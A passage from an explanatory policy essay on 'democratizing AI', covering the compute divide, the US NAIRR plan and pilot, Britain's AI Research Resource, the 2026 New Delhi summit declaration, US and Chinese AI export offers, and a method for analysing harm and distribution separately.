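The term "compute divide" comes from *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020). The study covered 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, according to *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a review of efficient training methods. Ahmed and Wahed found that large technology firms and elite universities came to dominate AI research after 2012, when researchers unexpectedly began to use graphics processors (GPUs) for deep learning. These firms and universities crowded out hundreds of mid-tier and lower-tier universities. Ahmed and Wahed attributed part of the divergence to unequal access to computing power.

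*US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) cites a more recent figure, based on models instead of papers. Companies made more than 90% of the notable models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked for 2025. This measure overstates companies' role in AI research because it doesn't count university work such as finding a serious flaw in someone else's model.

Ahmed and Wahed concluded that policymakers, universities and firms must tackle the divide in access to computing power to "democratize" AI. Their data on AI conference papers can show that smaller universities lost ground, but not whether the public lost anything. That depends on what those universities would have discovered and what their researchers did instead.

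### The 2023 plan

In 2020 Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, to set up a task force on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared system that would give researchers and students computing power, data, software and training. Congress asked the task force whether such a system was advisable as well as feasible. The task force had four members each from universities, government and private organizations, including a vice president at Google Cloud.

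In *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force uses "democratizing" to mean widening the range of people who develop AI, and promises to do this "for the benefit of all".

Unlike many people who talk about "democratizing AI", the task force gave reasons to expect a benefit. It argued that a narrow group of researchers has a narrow range of ideas and contributes to biased systems. Of the AI doctorates that US residents earned in 2020, 7% went to Hispanic graduates and 2% to Black graduates. The task force also expected the resource to support auditing, testing and safety research. It acknowledged growing concern about misuse and environmental damage, and proposed wider access, with safeguards, as part of the remedy. That may be right, but more researchers with more processors will also build more capable systems and use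 more electricity, and greater diversity doesn't solve either problem.

The proposed budget was $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and software, in three rounds two years apart to keep the equipment up to date. An independent organization would run the system for $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluators would get $5 million a year.

NAIRR would start with 48 to 60 million hours on machines with four GPUs each, enough to give 50,000 researchers about 1,000 hours each. Capacity would later triple, which could serve 150,000 people, or 75,000 people and up to 120 teams a year working on problems the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-4 came out two months after the task force reported, so even the full budget would not have put universities level with the leading firms, though it would have let many more universities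 study large models.

### The pilot and the law

Congress has not provided that money. President Biden instead ordered a pilot in October 2023, and NSF opened it in January 2024. PYMNTS covered the partnership under the headline *Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Others Join Federal Pilot to Democratize AI Access*. President Trump later revoked Biden's order, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still running.

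*The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, estimates that the six supercomputers and specialized AI systems available through the pilot had the combined power of roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI processor. It estimates that AI projects could use them for about 3.3 million hours. That is roughly a fifteenth of what the task force initially wanted, though the units don't match exactly.

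The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of NSF's work. On 1 September NSF announced a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. "Permanent" may be too strong, because the award is $35 million over five years, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). The money covers operations and coordination but not research or new machines, according to the call for proposals, which GrantExec reproduces as *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In August NSF announced a separate $100 million programme for regional AI infrastructure hubs, with which the new centre will coordinate.

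| | Task force's plan (2023) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, data and software | $2.25 billion over six years | Time on existing public machines, plus company contributions |
| Running the system | $55–65 million a year | $35 million over five years |
| Computing time | 48–60 million hours at first | About 3.3 million hours in the pilot, on CSET's estimate |
| Evaluation | $5 million a year for outside evaluators | The operations center sets success metrics, within NSF's requirements |

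No law yet requires NSF to run NAIRR. Members of Congress first proposed one, the CREATE AI Act, in 2023. The House Science Committee approved a new version 29 to 0 in June 2026, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), listed no further action as of September. Senators introduced their own version in April, and a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years also includes NAIRR, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

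The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) authorizes no money. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* explains that under the House bill, federal agencies and industry would donate what NAIRR needs. NSF's director must establish NAIRR if the director finds that the pilot "is successful", but the bill does not define success, and the director would be judging a pilot that NSF itself ran. In its September announcement, NSF had already declared that the pilot had demonstrated "both the demand for and the impact of" a national approach. There is certainly demand, as one would expect when supercomputer time is free, but demand is not evidence of impact.

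### The objection from AI Now and Data & Society

In October 2021, while the task force was still gathering opinions, AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two American institutes that study the social effects of technology, urged it to reconsider the whole idea. Their *Democratize AI?* (2021) makes two main objections.

AI Now Institute and Data & Society predicted that only the large technology firms could supply enough computing power in the short to medium term, so the government would have to license it from them. Public money would then expand the infrastructure of the firms whose power NAIRR was meant to balance, and make those firms harder to regulate. The two organisations quoted John Etchemendy of Stanford, a leading supporter of NAIRR, who had said that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years.

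The institutes also disputed the premise that wider access is a net benefit. They listed harms from existing AI, including discrimination in housing, lending and hiring, and carbon emissions from training large models. They argued that treating technical AI research as essential to the nation "forecloses discussion about whether society wants these systems in the first place". They considered the plan's definition of AI research too narrow, since lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups study AI without needing a supercomputer.

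They then suggested better ways to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, including scholarships for underrepresented students, positions in federal agencies for scholars of technology's social effects, and forums where the communities that AI harms most could influence its design. Failing that, they wanted NAIRR paused until the government had solved the privacy problems of sharing its data with researchers.

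The institutes were right to ask how else the money could be spent, but they gave no estimate of what scholarships or forums would achieve. They assumed their alternatives were valuable, much as NAIRR's supporters assumed AI research was. Evidence that lenders' and employers' systems discriminate also doesn't show that university research would make matters worse, and some of that research would expose the discrimination. The institutes partly answered this objection by arguing that companies can take a model that academics trained on public machines and put it to uses nobody reviewed, so ethical checks on who gets access would do little about later harm.

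### Research that firms will not fund

Supporters answer that some valuable research will not happen without public compute. Companies mostly pay for research that earns them money, and an independent test of their products may cost them money. *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, published in The Hill, predicted that a public research cloud would encourage basic and non-commercial work.

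This is a good argument and, like other arguments for scrutiny, it does not depend on AI being a net benefit. But it assumes that the research needs a lot of computing power and that the computing hours go to that research.

Some of the most influential outside research, such as Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of face-analysis programs, needed very little computing power. Other work needs powerful machines. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* gives the example of a University of Utah project in which doctoral students are testing whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, remain accurate and trustworthy. NSF adds that the work may speed up adoption of such models, so research on trustworthiness can widen the use of AI as well as check it.

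The pilot did give computing time to this kind of work. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists AI safety, reliability, security and privacy among the pilot's priorities, along with cancer, farming, manufacturing and climate. The first 35 projects included some on deepfake detection and AI safety, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). NSF's September announcement gives a total of more than 800 projects but not the share that dealt with safety.

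Public funding has its own political risks. Government Executive reports that in April 2025 NSF began terminating grants that the Department of Government Efficiency considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, including some on deepfake detection. Research that companies won't fund may therefore also lose its government funding, depending on who is in office.

Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)* makes a different case for publicly funded computing power, promising "a string of advancements in AI" and continued American leadership. This argument treats more AI research as the benefit, so the institutes' objection applies to it in full.

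### Who receives the hours

Researchers apply with a proposal and reviewers judge its merit. If a machine is oversubscribed, the project moves, where possible, to one with room, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the House bill, users would have to belong to a US university, nonprofit, federal agency or federally funded research centre, or to a small business that has already received federal funding, so a startup without it would be ineligible.

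The named recipients include the Utah students and David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry and received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer. The compute divide had not crowded Baker out, though his work may well be the best use of the time. Reviewers who choose by merit will often choose people like him. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* points out that smaller institutions lack AI expertise as well as computing, which makes it harder for them to write a winning proposal or use the hours well.

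NSF counts over 800 NAIRR projects and "thousands of innovators and students". Finding out whether NAIRR has narrowed the divide that Ahmed and Wahed described would require data on computing hours by type of institution and on how many applicants from smaller universities reviewers turned down.

Britain's AI Research Resource publishes slightly more information. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects on its first two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. That averages about ten projects each, which could hide large differences between universities. There was enough capacity for everyone during the period the evaluators studied, but demand has since begun to strain it, partly because Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, also gives computing time to startups. Academics may soon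 have to compete with companies for a resource whose main users have been universities.

### Who profits from supplying them

The forecast that the government would have to rent from big technology companies has turned out mostly wrong so far. The six systems that CSET describes belong to universities and national laboratories. The pilot also offers credits for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) manages, but Congress never approved the large purchases that the institutes feared.

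Firms that make parts for public supercomputers still earn money from them. The UK government names Nvidia, HPE, Dell and Intel as partners in its resource. Etchemendy's worry that the machines would become obsolete also has some basis, though they are ageing more slowly than he suggested. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world rankings and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

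Even under the task force's plan, the direct subsidy would have been small. The $2.25 billion over six years works out at $375 million a year across all suppliers, less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Sums of this size seem unlikely to decide how powerful the largest technology companies become.

Donations could matter more than sales. A company that donates time on idle machines gives up much less than the list price, and students who learn on its platform may go on using it at work. The task force proposed that companies could contribute computing, data or models in return for access to NAIRR's resources, recruits, or the chance to learn from its users' research. NSF now counts more than 25 private partners. The House bill would make NAIRR more dependent on donors, and a resource that runs on gifts can offer only what donors choose to give. A company has little reason to donate computing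 for an audit of its own model. The bill avoids paying large technology firms, as the institutes wanted, but may give those firms more influence over the research.

Klosowski, who supports shared infrastructure, suggests agreements that state what each partner gets back, whether computing time, access to the finished model or a share of the funding. Publishing those agreements would let outsiders judge whether a donation is a gift or cheap marketing.

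### Whether the research is worth the money

According to Salmon, the British government has released a report with a central estimate of a £6 return for every £1 of public spending on AI compute. The report accompanied an evaluation of the AI Research Resource by the consultancy London Economics.

The evaluation rests partly on a survey of users, the vast majority of whom said that the benefits outweighed the time and resources it took them to get access. That comparison leaves out the £250 million that taxpayers had invested, and people who receive free supercomputer time are not neutral judges of it. About two-fifths said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, but the survey can't show how many of these would have appeared anyway. Some probably would have, because according to another government-commissioned study, nearly half of users of advanced computing already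 work on local or private clusters and much of industry rents from commercial clouds.

A return of £6 for every £1 is also hard to judge without knowing what the money would have earned elsewhere (its opportunity cost). London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) estimates a return of £8.30 for every £1 of public funding on a machine that was not built specially for AI. That makes £6 look less impressive, but the two figures aren't similar enough to show that money spent on a machine like ARCHER2 would earn more than money spent on AI compute. ARCHER2's figure covers five years of operation, while Britain's AI machines are new, and an average return is a poor guide to what the next pound would earn.

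The NAIRR pilot's four general-purpose supercomputers also run simulations, data analysis and searches for new materials. If they were already at capacity, the time given to AI projects was taken from other research, a loss that no budget shows. Judging whether that was a good trade would require knowing which projects had to wait.

None of these evaluations measures harm. In December 2025 DSIT (2025), then the British department responsible for science, paid London Economics £214,422.50 under a related contract to develop a framework only for "quantifying the benefits" of investment in AI computing. In the United States, the task force wanted evaluators to track publications, patents and economic impact, but a method for making convincing fake voices could score well on all three.

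The task force had one excellent idea, which was to keep data on declined proposals as well as successful ones. Evaluators could then compare applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed it, and see how much the computing added. If they also recorded what the declined researchers did instead, they would learn something about opportunity cost. According to NSF's call for proposals, the operations center will write NAIRR's success metrics, so it could still adopt this idea.

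Evaluators would need to measure harm separately. Each year, they could draw a random sample of finished projects and find out who used the resulting models or methods, and for what. They would miss some misuse, and they would have to start years after the projects ended. Electricity use is much easier to measure because the computers' operators already pay for it.

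## National AI programmes and the divide between countries

Britain and the United States subsidize processors so that smaller universities and firms can do AI research alongside richer ones. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, governments made a similar argument about countries, saying that a few have most of the chips, models and data and that the others want a share. The summit's New Delhi Declaration has more endorsers than the declaration of any earlier AI summit.

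### What the New Delhi Declaration assumes

The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, begins with the governments' belief that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". By the negation test, this statement presupposes that AI has benefits, because someone who denies it, and thinks AI does best when a few countries keep the benefits, still accepts that there are benefits.

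Elsewhere the governments state the benefit openly, writing that AI "holds the potential to uplift all sections of society" and that wide adoption has "unprecedented potential" to drive development. These are claims rather than presuppositions, because denying them means denying the benefit itself. They are hard to refute, though, because a technology can have potential for decades without uplifting anyone. The governments give no evidence for either claim, but declarations rarely include evidence.

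The declaration's section on "Democratizing AI Resources" aims for all countries to be able to "develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens". This may mean that countries should deploy only the AI that benefits their citizens, which would require each government to find out which AI does. Or it may mean that deploying AI benefits citizens, which is the benefit premise. The second reading fits better because the declaration does not call for governments to find out which AI is beneficial.

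The governments say very little about harms. They recognize AI's growing demands on "energy, infrastructure, and natural resources". They note that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important, but name none. They want workers to learn new skills for an AI-driven economy, which suggests that some jobs will change, but they do not mention job losses. The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear, nor do surveillance, discrimination or fraud.

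The assumption does little harm in the declaration, because the declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and commits nobody to buying or building anything. The assumption matters more when a government spends money based on it.

Accounts of the summit differ on how many countries endorsed the text. The ministry's list has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries, the European Union (EU) and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a lower figure because it dates from 24 February, when countries were still joining. In a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD in *For People, Planet, and Progress*. They probably counted the two organizations twice.

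The 90 countries include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, so a text they could all accept was unlikely to be demanding. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are on the list. Nigeria, South Africa and both Congos are missing.

### The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

The governments also "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which stops short of adopting it. The declaration describes the charter as a voluntary, non-binding framework to promote access to basic AI resources, support innovation that suits local needs, and strengthen each country's AI industry and research within its own laws. According to Singh and colleagues, 25 countries and international organizations have endorsed the charter, just over a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration.

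In the podcast *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, Singh and Garg (2026) discuss how the charter came about. Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian official, chaired the working group behind it, which had members from over 30 countries. The group also proposed MAITRI, a platform that would connect governments and researchers to computing power, data and models so that no country has to start from scratch. Digital Watch's summary of a summit session, *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), describes the idea as treating these resources as digital public goods.

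"Democratic" here mainly means that more countries can develop AI. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* (2026) reports on an article by two people from the Indian government's AI programme, who want developing nations to become "AI makers" rather than "AI takers". The goal is coherent, but a country could reach it without its citizens benefiting from the AI or having any say in it.

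### How the summits moved from safety to diffusion

The New Delhi meeting was the fourth in a series that began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Singh and colleagues counted how often each summit's declaration mentioned "AI safety".

| Summit | References to "AI safety" | Endorsers | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
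| Seoul, May 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU | India, China, Brazil, South Africa |
| Paris, February 2025 | 6 | Nearly 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD | Nigeria, South Africa |

At Bletchley, countries and companies agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release, and several governments then set up AI safety institutes. In Seoul, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. In New Delhi, 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, promised instead to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI serves poorly.

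Governments of poorer countries had good reasons to want this change. Garg's working group consulted widely and repeatedly heard that computing power is concentrated in a few places, good data is scarce, countries depend on foreign platforms, and much of the Global South might be unable to take part in AI-driven development or benefit from it. A health minister who has too few doctors and whose country will never train a frontier model has little use for an agreement on how to test such models. Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* reports that some participants saw the first summit in the Global South as a chance for those countries to influence global rules.

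Poorer countries wanted access on the agenda, and the American government wanted safety off it. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement, and in New Delhi the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, complained that international forums maintained an "atmosphere of fear". He said that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and isolates developing countries (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). A declaration with much on access and nothing on safety satisfied both, although widening access does not require dropping safety.

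Word counts exaggerate the change somewhat. The working group on trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools for the Global South. The declaration includes a "Trusted AI Commons" that sounds much the same, so some of the substance was kept under another name.

### The evidence for a divide

The inequality is large. Africa has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to *From Divide to Delivery*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. India generates nearly 20% of the world's data and has about 3% of its data-centre capacity. Kratsios told the summit that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, a sum no developing country's government could match. The strongest closed models are American and the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese.

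Languages follow a similar pattern. Singh and colleagues argue that the gap between them begins with who produces and digitizes text in a language and who takes part in collecting it, whereas developers usually treat the problem as a lack of data. If Singh and colleagues are right, funding datasets will achieve little in places where nobody has paid for the earlier work.

Microsoft estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. Adoption also grew nearly twice as fast in the North. Microsoft sells these tools, so its estimates warrant some caution, though it calls its data the strongest cross-country measure available.

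Some people lack access because a company has not opened its service to them. Congolese users could not officially get Claude, Anthropic's model, until September 2026. This illustrates the complaint behind talk of a divide between countries, because an American company made the decision and Congolese people had no part in it. Anyone with enough computing power and a good connection could download an open-weight model instead, but many would have had neither.

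By Microsoft's figures, about three-quarters of working-age people even in the richest countries did not use AI, so a country that is "falling behind" has a smaller minority of users. Because the South has several times as many working-age people, most users must already live there. Kratsios said that over three-quarters of the billion people on America's leading AI platforms were outside the United States. The gap still matters, but it therefore lies more in who owns and earns from AI than in who has tried it.

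### Whether adoption raises incomes

These figures measure capacity and use, while the expected gains are mostly forecasts. In *How to bridge the global AI divide*, Signé (2026) gives a figure of $1.2 trillion for Africa by 2030, alongside warnings about displaced jobs and mismatched skills. Africa's economy produces roughly $3 trillion a year. If the forecast means extra output each year, it implies about 40% growth from AI alone within four years, which is very hard to believe. A total over several years is more plausible, but then it should not appear beside annual figures.

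The trials in Nigerian schools and Kenyan clinics each measured the effect of a single tool, on test scores in Nigeria and treatment failures in Kenya. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* explains why such effects may not add up to higher incomes. Countries differ sharply in their ability to turn access into productivity, jobs or better public services, because many have weak electricity supplies, connections, data, skills, management and institutions. The World Bank recommends "small AI", meaning affordable tools for specific tasks that people adapt to local languages. This advice about which AI to adopt is more useful than a target for how many people should use it.

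*Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 study by Kapur and Rosenberg from the American think tank New America, reaches a similar conclusion from interviews, surveys and case studies in the Global South. It finds that adoption depends more on how well a tool fits the systems around it than on its benchmark performance, and that gaps in adoption compound for people whom society already excludes, particularly women. Kapur and Rosenberg wanted to learn how to embed AI better, so they treat adoption as the goal. But their main finding also gives governments a reason for doubt about adoption, because a tool that fits badly will waste money and may do harm.

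If the South caught up with the North's 24.7%, there would be about 11 more users for every 100 people of working age. If each earned the average wage and AI raised it by 5%, total earnings would rise by about 0.5%. The gain would disappear if one worker in every 100 also lost half of their earnings because of AI. The sizes of both effects are invented for illustration. Workers could also lose earnings without any local adoption, because a foreign client can replace them with a chatbot. Reliable estimates of both effects would be more useful to a finance minister than another survey of who uses AI.

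The Global AI Impact Commons, one of the main products of the New Delhi summit, is an online library of AI projects that have already shown measurable benefits, such as Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms that African courts are now piloting. It records what each tool needs and what it achieved, so that officials elsewhere can copy it. But an official who reads only about successes will overestimate the chance of another, even if every entry is accurate. This is an example of Rogers's pro-innovation bias. Singh and colleagues suggest adding "failure stories" about projects that missed their goals or harmed people, which would take little effort and make the rest of the library more believable.

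### Costs that fall on people who do not use AI

India's national programme is the clearest example of such costs. The government was offering more than 38,000 processors as public infrastructure and aimed for 100,000 by the end of 2026. It has also given a long tax holiday to cloud companies that use data centres in India. Around the summit, Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, the Adani group pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres run on renewable power, and Google announced a $15 billion AI hub.

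Most of India's data centres are in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai, which Singh and colleagues call the country's most water-stressed cities. A 2019 government report found that almost 600 million Indians faced high to extreme water stress. Data centres that draw cooling water from the ground or the city supply compete with farms and households for it. Singh and colleagues cite estimates that data centres' water consumption will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030.

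The estimate of 150 billion litres is hard to reconcile with another figure Singh and colleagues cite, 25.5 million litres a year per megawatt. At that rate, 150 billion litres would take nearly 6,000 megawatts of data centres, several times what India is usually thought to have had in 2025. The larger figure may include water that power stations use. Whatever the exact amount, a household in Chennai with a dry tap bears the burden of this water use whether or not anyone in it has ever used a chatbot. India has signed voluntary principles on efficient AI, but Singh and colleagues note that it has no binding requirements.

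Measuring the divide country by country also hides the harm of surveillance. A country may gain access to AI through its hospitals or its police, and either narrows the gap. The declaration's endorsers include Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021 and citizens might well prefer that their government not gain access to AI.

A country can become more dependent on foreign suppliers as it adopts more AI. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary describes high entry costs and reliance on foreign suppliers across the Global South. Some of this reliance is adverse incorporation, with whole countries supplying data or cheap labour. Reliance also leaves countries vulnerable to being cut off. Garg's group heard this worry before the summit, and the US government's June order to Anthropic showed that it was justified.

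### The American offer and the Chinese one

In New Delhi, Kratsios used the divide as an argument for exports. He said that developing countries were "falling behind" at a turning point, and that the remedy was the "American AI stack", meaning chips, data centres, models and applications from American suppliers. He defined AI sovereignty as owning and using the best technology, and told governments not to wait until they had "tried and failed" to build everything themselves. He has a point, because the AI supply chain is so complex that no country could realistically make all of it, and a poor country that tried would waste a lot of money.

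The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists what the United States is offering. The Treasury is starting a fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to AI adoption, and several American agencies are providing finance. A new branch of the Peace Corps will send technical volunteers. The Commerce Department will include leading AI companies from partner countries in the American export packages.

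Kratsios said that the financing was to help developing countries pay to import the American stack, so it also supports American suppliers. He described the administration's plan as "a strategy for winning the AI race". Exports can serve the seller and still help the buyer, as most trade does. But a seller is a poor judge of whether the buyer needs the product, and Kratsios offered no evidence that adoption had raised incomes anywhere. He said that AI would bring prosperity if people used it well, but the exports would go ahead whether or not they did.

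In the same speech, he dismissed "equity" as a "risk-focused" obsession that becomes an excuse for bureaucracy, yet the claim that developing countries are falling behind is a claim about inequality. He apparently accepts equity as an argument for sales, though he objects to it as an argument for rules.

China's government presents AI as an international public good. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Economists define a public good as something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish. Downloadable model weights, the strongest of which come from Chinese companies, nearly fit that definition, but the processors, electricity and engineers that a country needs to run them do not. The term also implies that AI is beneficial.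 Economists call shared harms such as polluted air "public bads", and a model that helps criminals everywhere is partly a public bad.

China gains from this offer as well. Countries that build on Chinese models need American suppliers less, and Chinese companies gain customers. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, treats the growing technology offers from China, India and the Gulf states as new choices for the Global South and as a challenge to American leadership. In Americas Quarterly's *The Battle for Latin America's AI Future* (2026), two experts urge the United States to pursue "strategic displacement" of Chinese technology in the region, which would mean judging a Brazilian hospital's AI system by its supplier.

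The two offers carry different risks for the buyer. Kratsios promised infrastructure that would belong to the customer ("They build it; it's yours"). That may be true of data centres, but it was not true of access to American closed models, as the June order showed four months later. A country that has downloaded Chinese weights can keep running them whatever Beijing decides, but it depends on Chinese companies for the next version and inherits the weak safeguards that testers found in GLM-5.3. Kratsios also hinted at political bias in Chinese models when he said American ones came "without embedded political orthodoxies".

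Competition between suppliers improves a buyer's bargaining position. Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, suggests that African countries take advantage of this by using the best foreign models while building their own tools on downloaded ones. The downloaded models would run on a worker's phone, and no "directive in Washington" could turn them off. Models that fit on a phone are still weak, but they may be good enough for a narrow task in a local language.

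### Whether staying out protects a country

A minister in a poor country might reply that AI's harms will arrive anyway, so the country should at least get the benefits. American companies could replace call-centre workers in Manila with chatbots even if nobody in the Philippines uses AI. Criminals abroad can use open-weight models to attack a Kenyan bank. Emissions from data centres in Virginia warm the whole planet.

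The premise is right. But for a harm to count as a reason to adopt AI, adoption has to reduce it. Let *G* be what a country gains from adopting AI, *C* the new costs that adoption creates at home, *H* the harm it suffers from other countries' AI if it stays out, and *H′* that harm if it adopts. Adopting is better when

*G* − *C* + (*H* − *H′*) > 0.

If foreign AI does the same harm either way, *H* and *H′* are equal and cancel out. The remaining question is whether *G* is greater than *C*, which the minister seemed to avoid.

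So the argument works for some harms and fails for others. A bank that uses AI to find flaws in its own systems becomes harder to rob, so *H′* is smaller than *H* and the parity argument applies. It fails for emissions from Virginia, which stay the same whatever Kenya does. The call centre falls in between, because if it adopts AI, it may keep its American client but will probably do the work with fewer people. The owner then avoids most of the harm but many of the staff do not, and a calculation for the whole country would not show this difference.

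Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that staying out of AI would also harm developing countries, even though many of their governments have too much debt for expensive AI industrial policies, whose full costs they often measure poorly. His alternative is to improve governance and make it easier for businesses to put AI to productive use. This seems right, and it suggests that governments should decide on each use of AI separately instead of choosing to be "in" or "out". The Kenyan clinics' tool cost about four US cents per patient and needed no national data centre. A government can buy that and decline facial recognition for its police, or lease a foreign model for its tax office without promising anyone land and water. Each of these uses has its own *G* and *C*, which a national adoption rate lumps together.

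A country can't reduce some of AI's harms by adopting the technology, and needs other countries to act, for example by setting rules on releasing dangerous models or compensating for lost work. Kratsios said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", and the New Delhi Declaration doesn't address harms that cross borders. Poorer countries therefore won more attention to access at the same summit where the summit series stopped discussing the problems they are least able to solve alone.

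The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, could take these up again without giving up on access. Singh and colleagues propose that Switzerland start talks on an international laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, to audit AI models worldwide. Testing models is expensive, and for now mostly large companies and a few rich states' institutes do it. With such a laboratory, a health ministry in Rwanda could find out whether a model works in Kinyarwanda, and how easily someone could misuse it, before deciding whether to allow it in its clinics.

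## How to analyse harm and distribution separately

A health ministry that has learned how well a model works in Kinyarwanda, and how easily someone could misuse it, still has to decide whether to allow it. It needs to know whether the model would do more good than harm, and also whether the good and the harm would fall fairly on different people. An analyst can keep these questions apart by working in this order:

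1. Name the policy and the alternative to it.
2. Estimate the effects on the people who would use the technology.
3. Estimate the harm to everyone else, including rare and severe harm.
4. Break both estimates down by group.
5. Apply a view of what is fair.
6. State who decides, and what they could undo later.

Steps 2 and 3 together give the net benefit, and step 4 is the distributional analysis. An analyst doesn't need a view of fairness until step 5. Arguments for "democratizing AI" often begin at step 5, with a gap in access, before anyone has estimated the effects of access.

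### The steps applied to a school subscription

An analyst could compare a plan to buy an AI subscription for every secondary school pupil in a country with buying nothing, spending the same money on human tutors, or starting with some schools only. The choice of alternative affects every later figure. If many pupils already use free chatbots at home, they would still have AI without the subscription, so the analyst should count only what the subscription adds.

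The best evidence for step 2 would come from a trial that used a similar tool with similar pupils and tested them some months after the last session. The estimate also has to allow for pupils who never open the tool. If a fifth of pupils use it regularly and gain 0.1 standard deviations each, and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.02 standard deviations.

The harms in step 3 fall on people other than the user. Some pupils may make humiliating fake pictures of their classmates, and pupils who write their own essays may fall behind those who don't in the rankings. Other school programmes lose funding. A rare but severe harm would be the theft of records on every pupil in the country from the one company that holds them. Omitting such an event because nobody knows how likely it is has the same effect on the total as treating it as impossible.

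Step 4 needs more than averages. In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more from AI lessons, so the average gain could be good even if one group gained nothing. The groups also need to be narrow. If each person in the poorest tenth of the population loses 10 units under a policy and nobody else is affected, dividing the population into quarters will show an average loss of only 4 units per person in the poorest quarter.

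Two ministers could agree on all of these figures and still disagree at step 5 about whether a gain for strong pupils makes up for a loss for weak ones. At step 6, they would record whether parliament, the ministry or each school makes the decision. They would also note that a government can easily end a one-year contract but can't recover stolen records or give pupils back a wasted year.

### Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis

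Health economists have worked out most of these steps in detail. Standard cost-effectiveness analysis is used to find the programmes that add the most health for the money, whoever gets it. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, 2015) explains how to include inequality as well. The analyst starts with the years of life each social group can expect now, counting a year in poor health as less than a full year, and then models how each option would change those figures. Judging which differences are unfair, and how much total health is worth giving up to reduce them, comes last.

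Asaria and colleagues use the example of bowel cancer screening in England, where the health service posts a test kit to people aged 60 to 74. People in poor areas are less likely to return it. Among men in areas with relatively few residents from the Indian subcontinent, the estimated return rate was 66% in the least deprived places and 42% in the most deprived. They compared four options: no screening, standard screening, screening with a £3.50 reminder to everyone, and screening with a £7 reminder only to people in the poorest areas or those with the most residents from the Indian subcontinent. They assumed that the £3.50 reminder would raise the return rate by 6 percentage points and the £7 reminder by 12.

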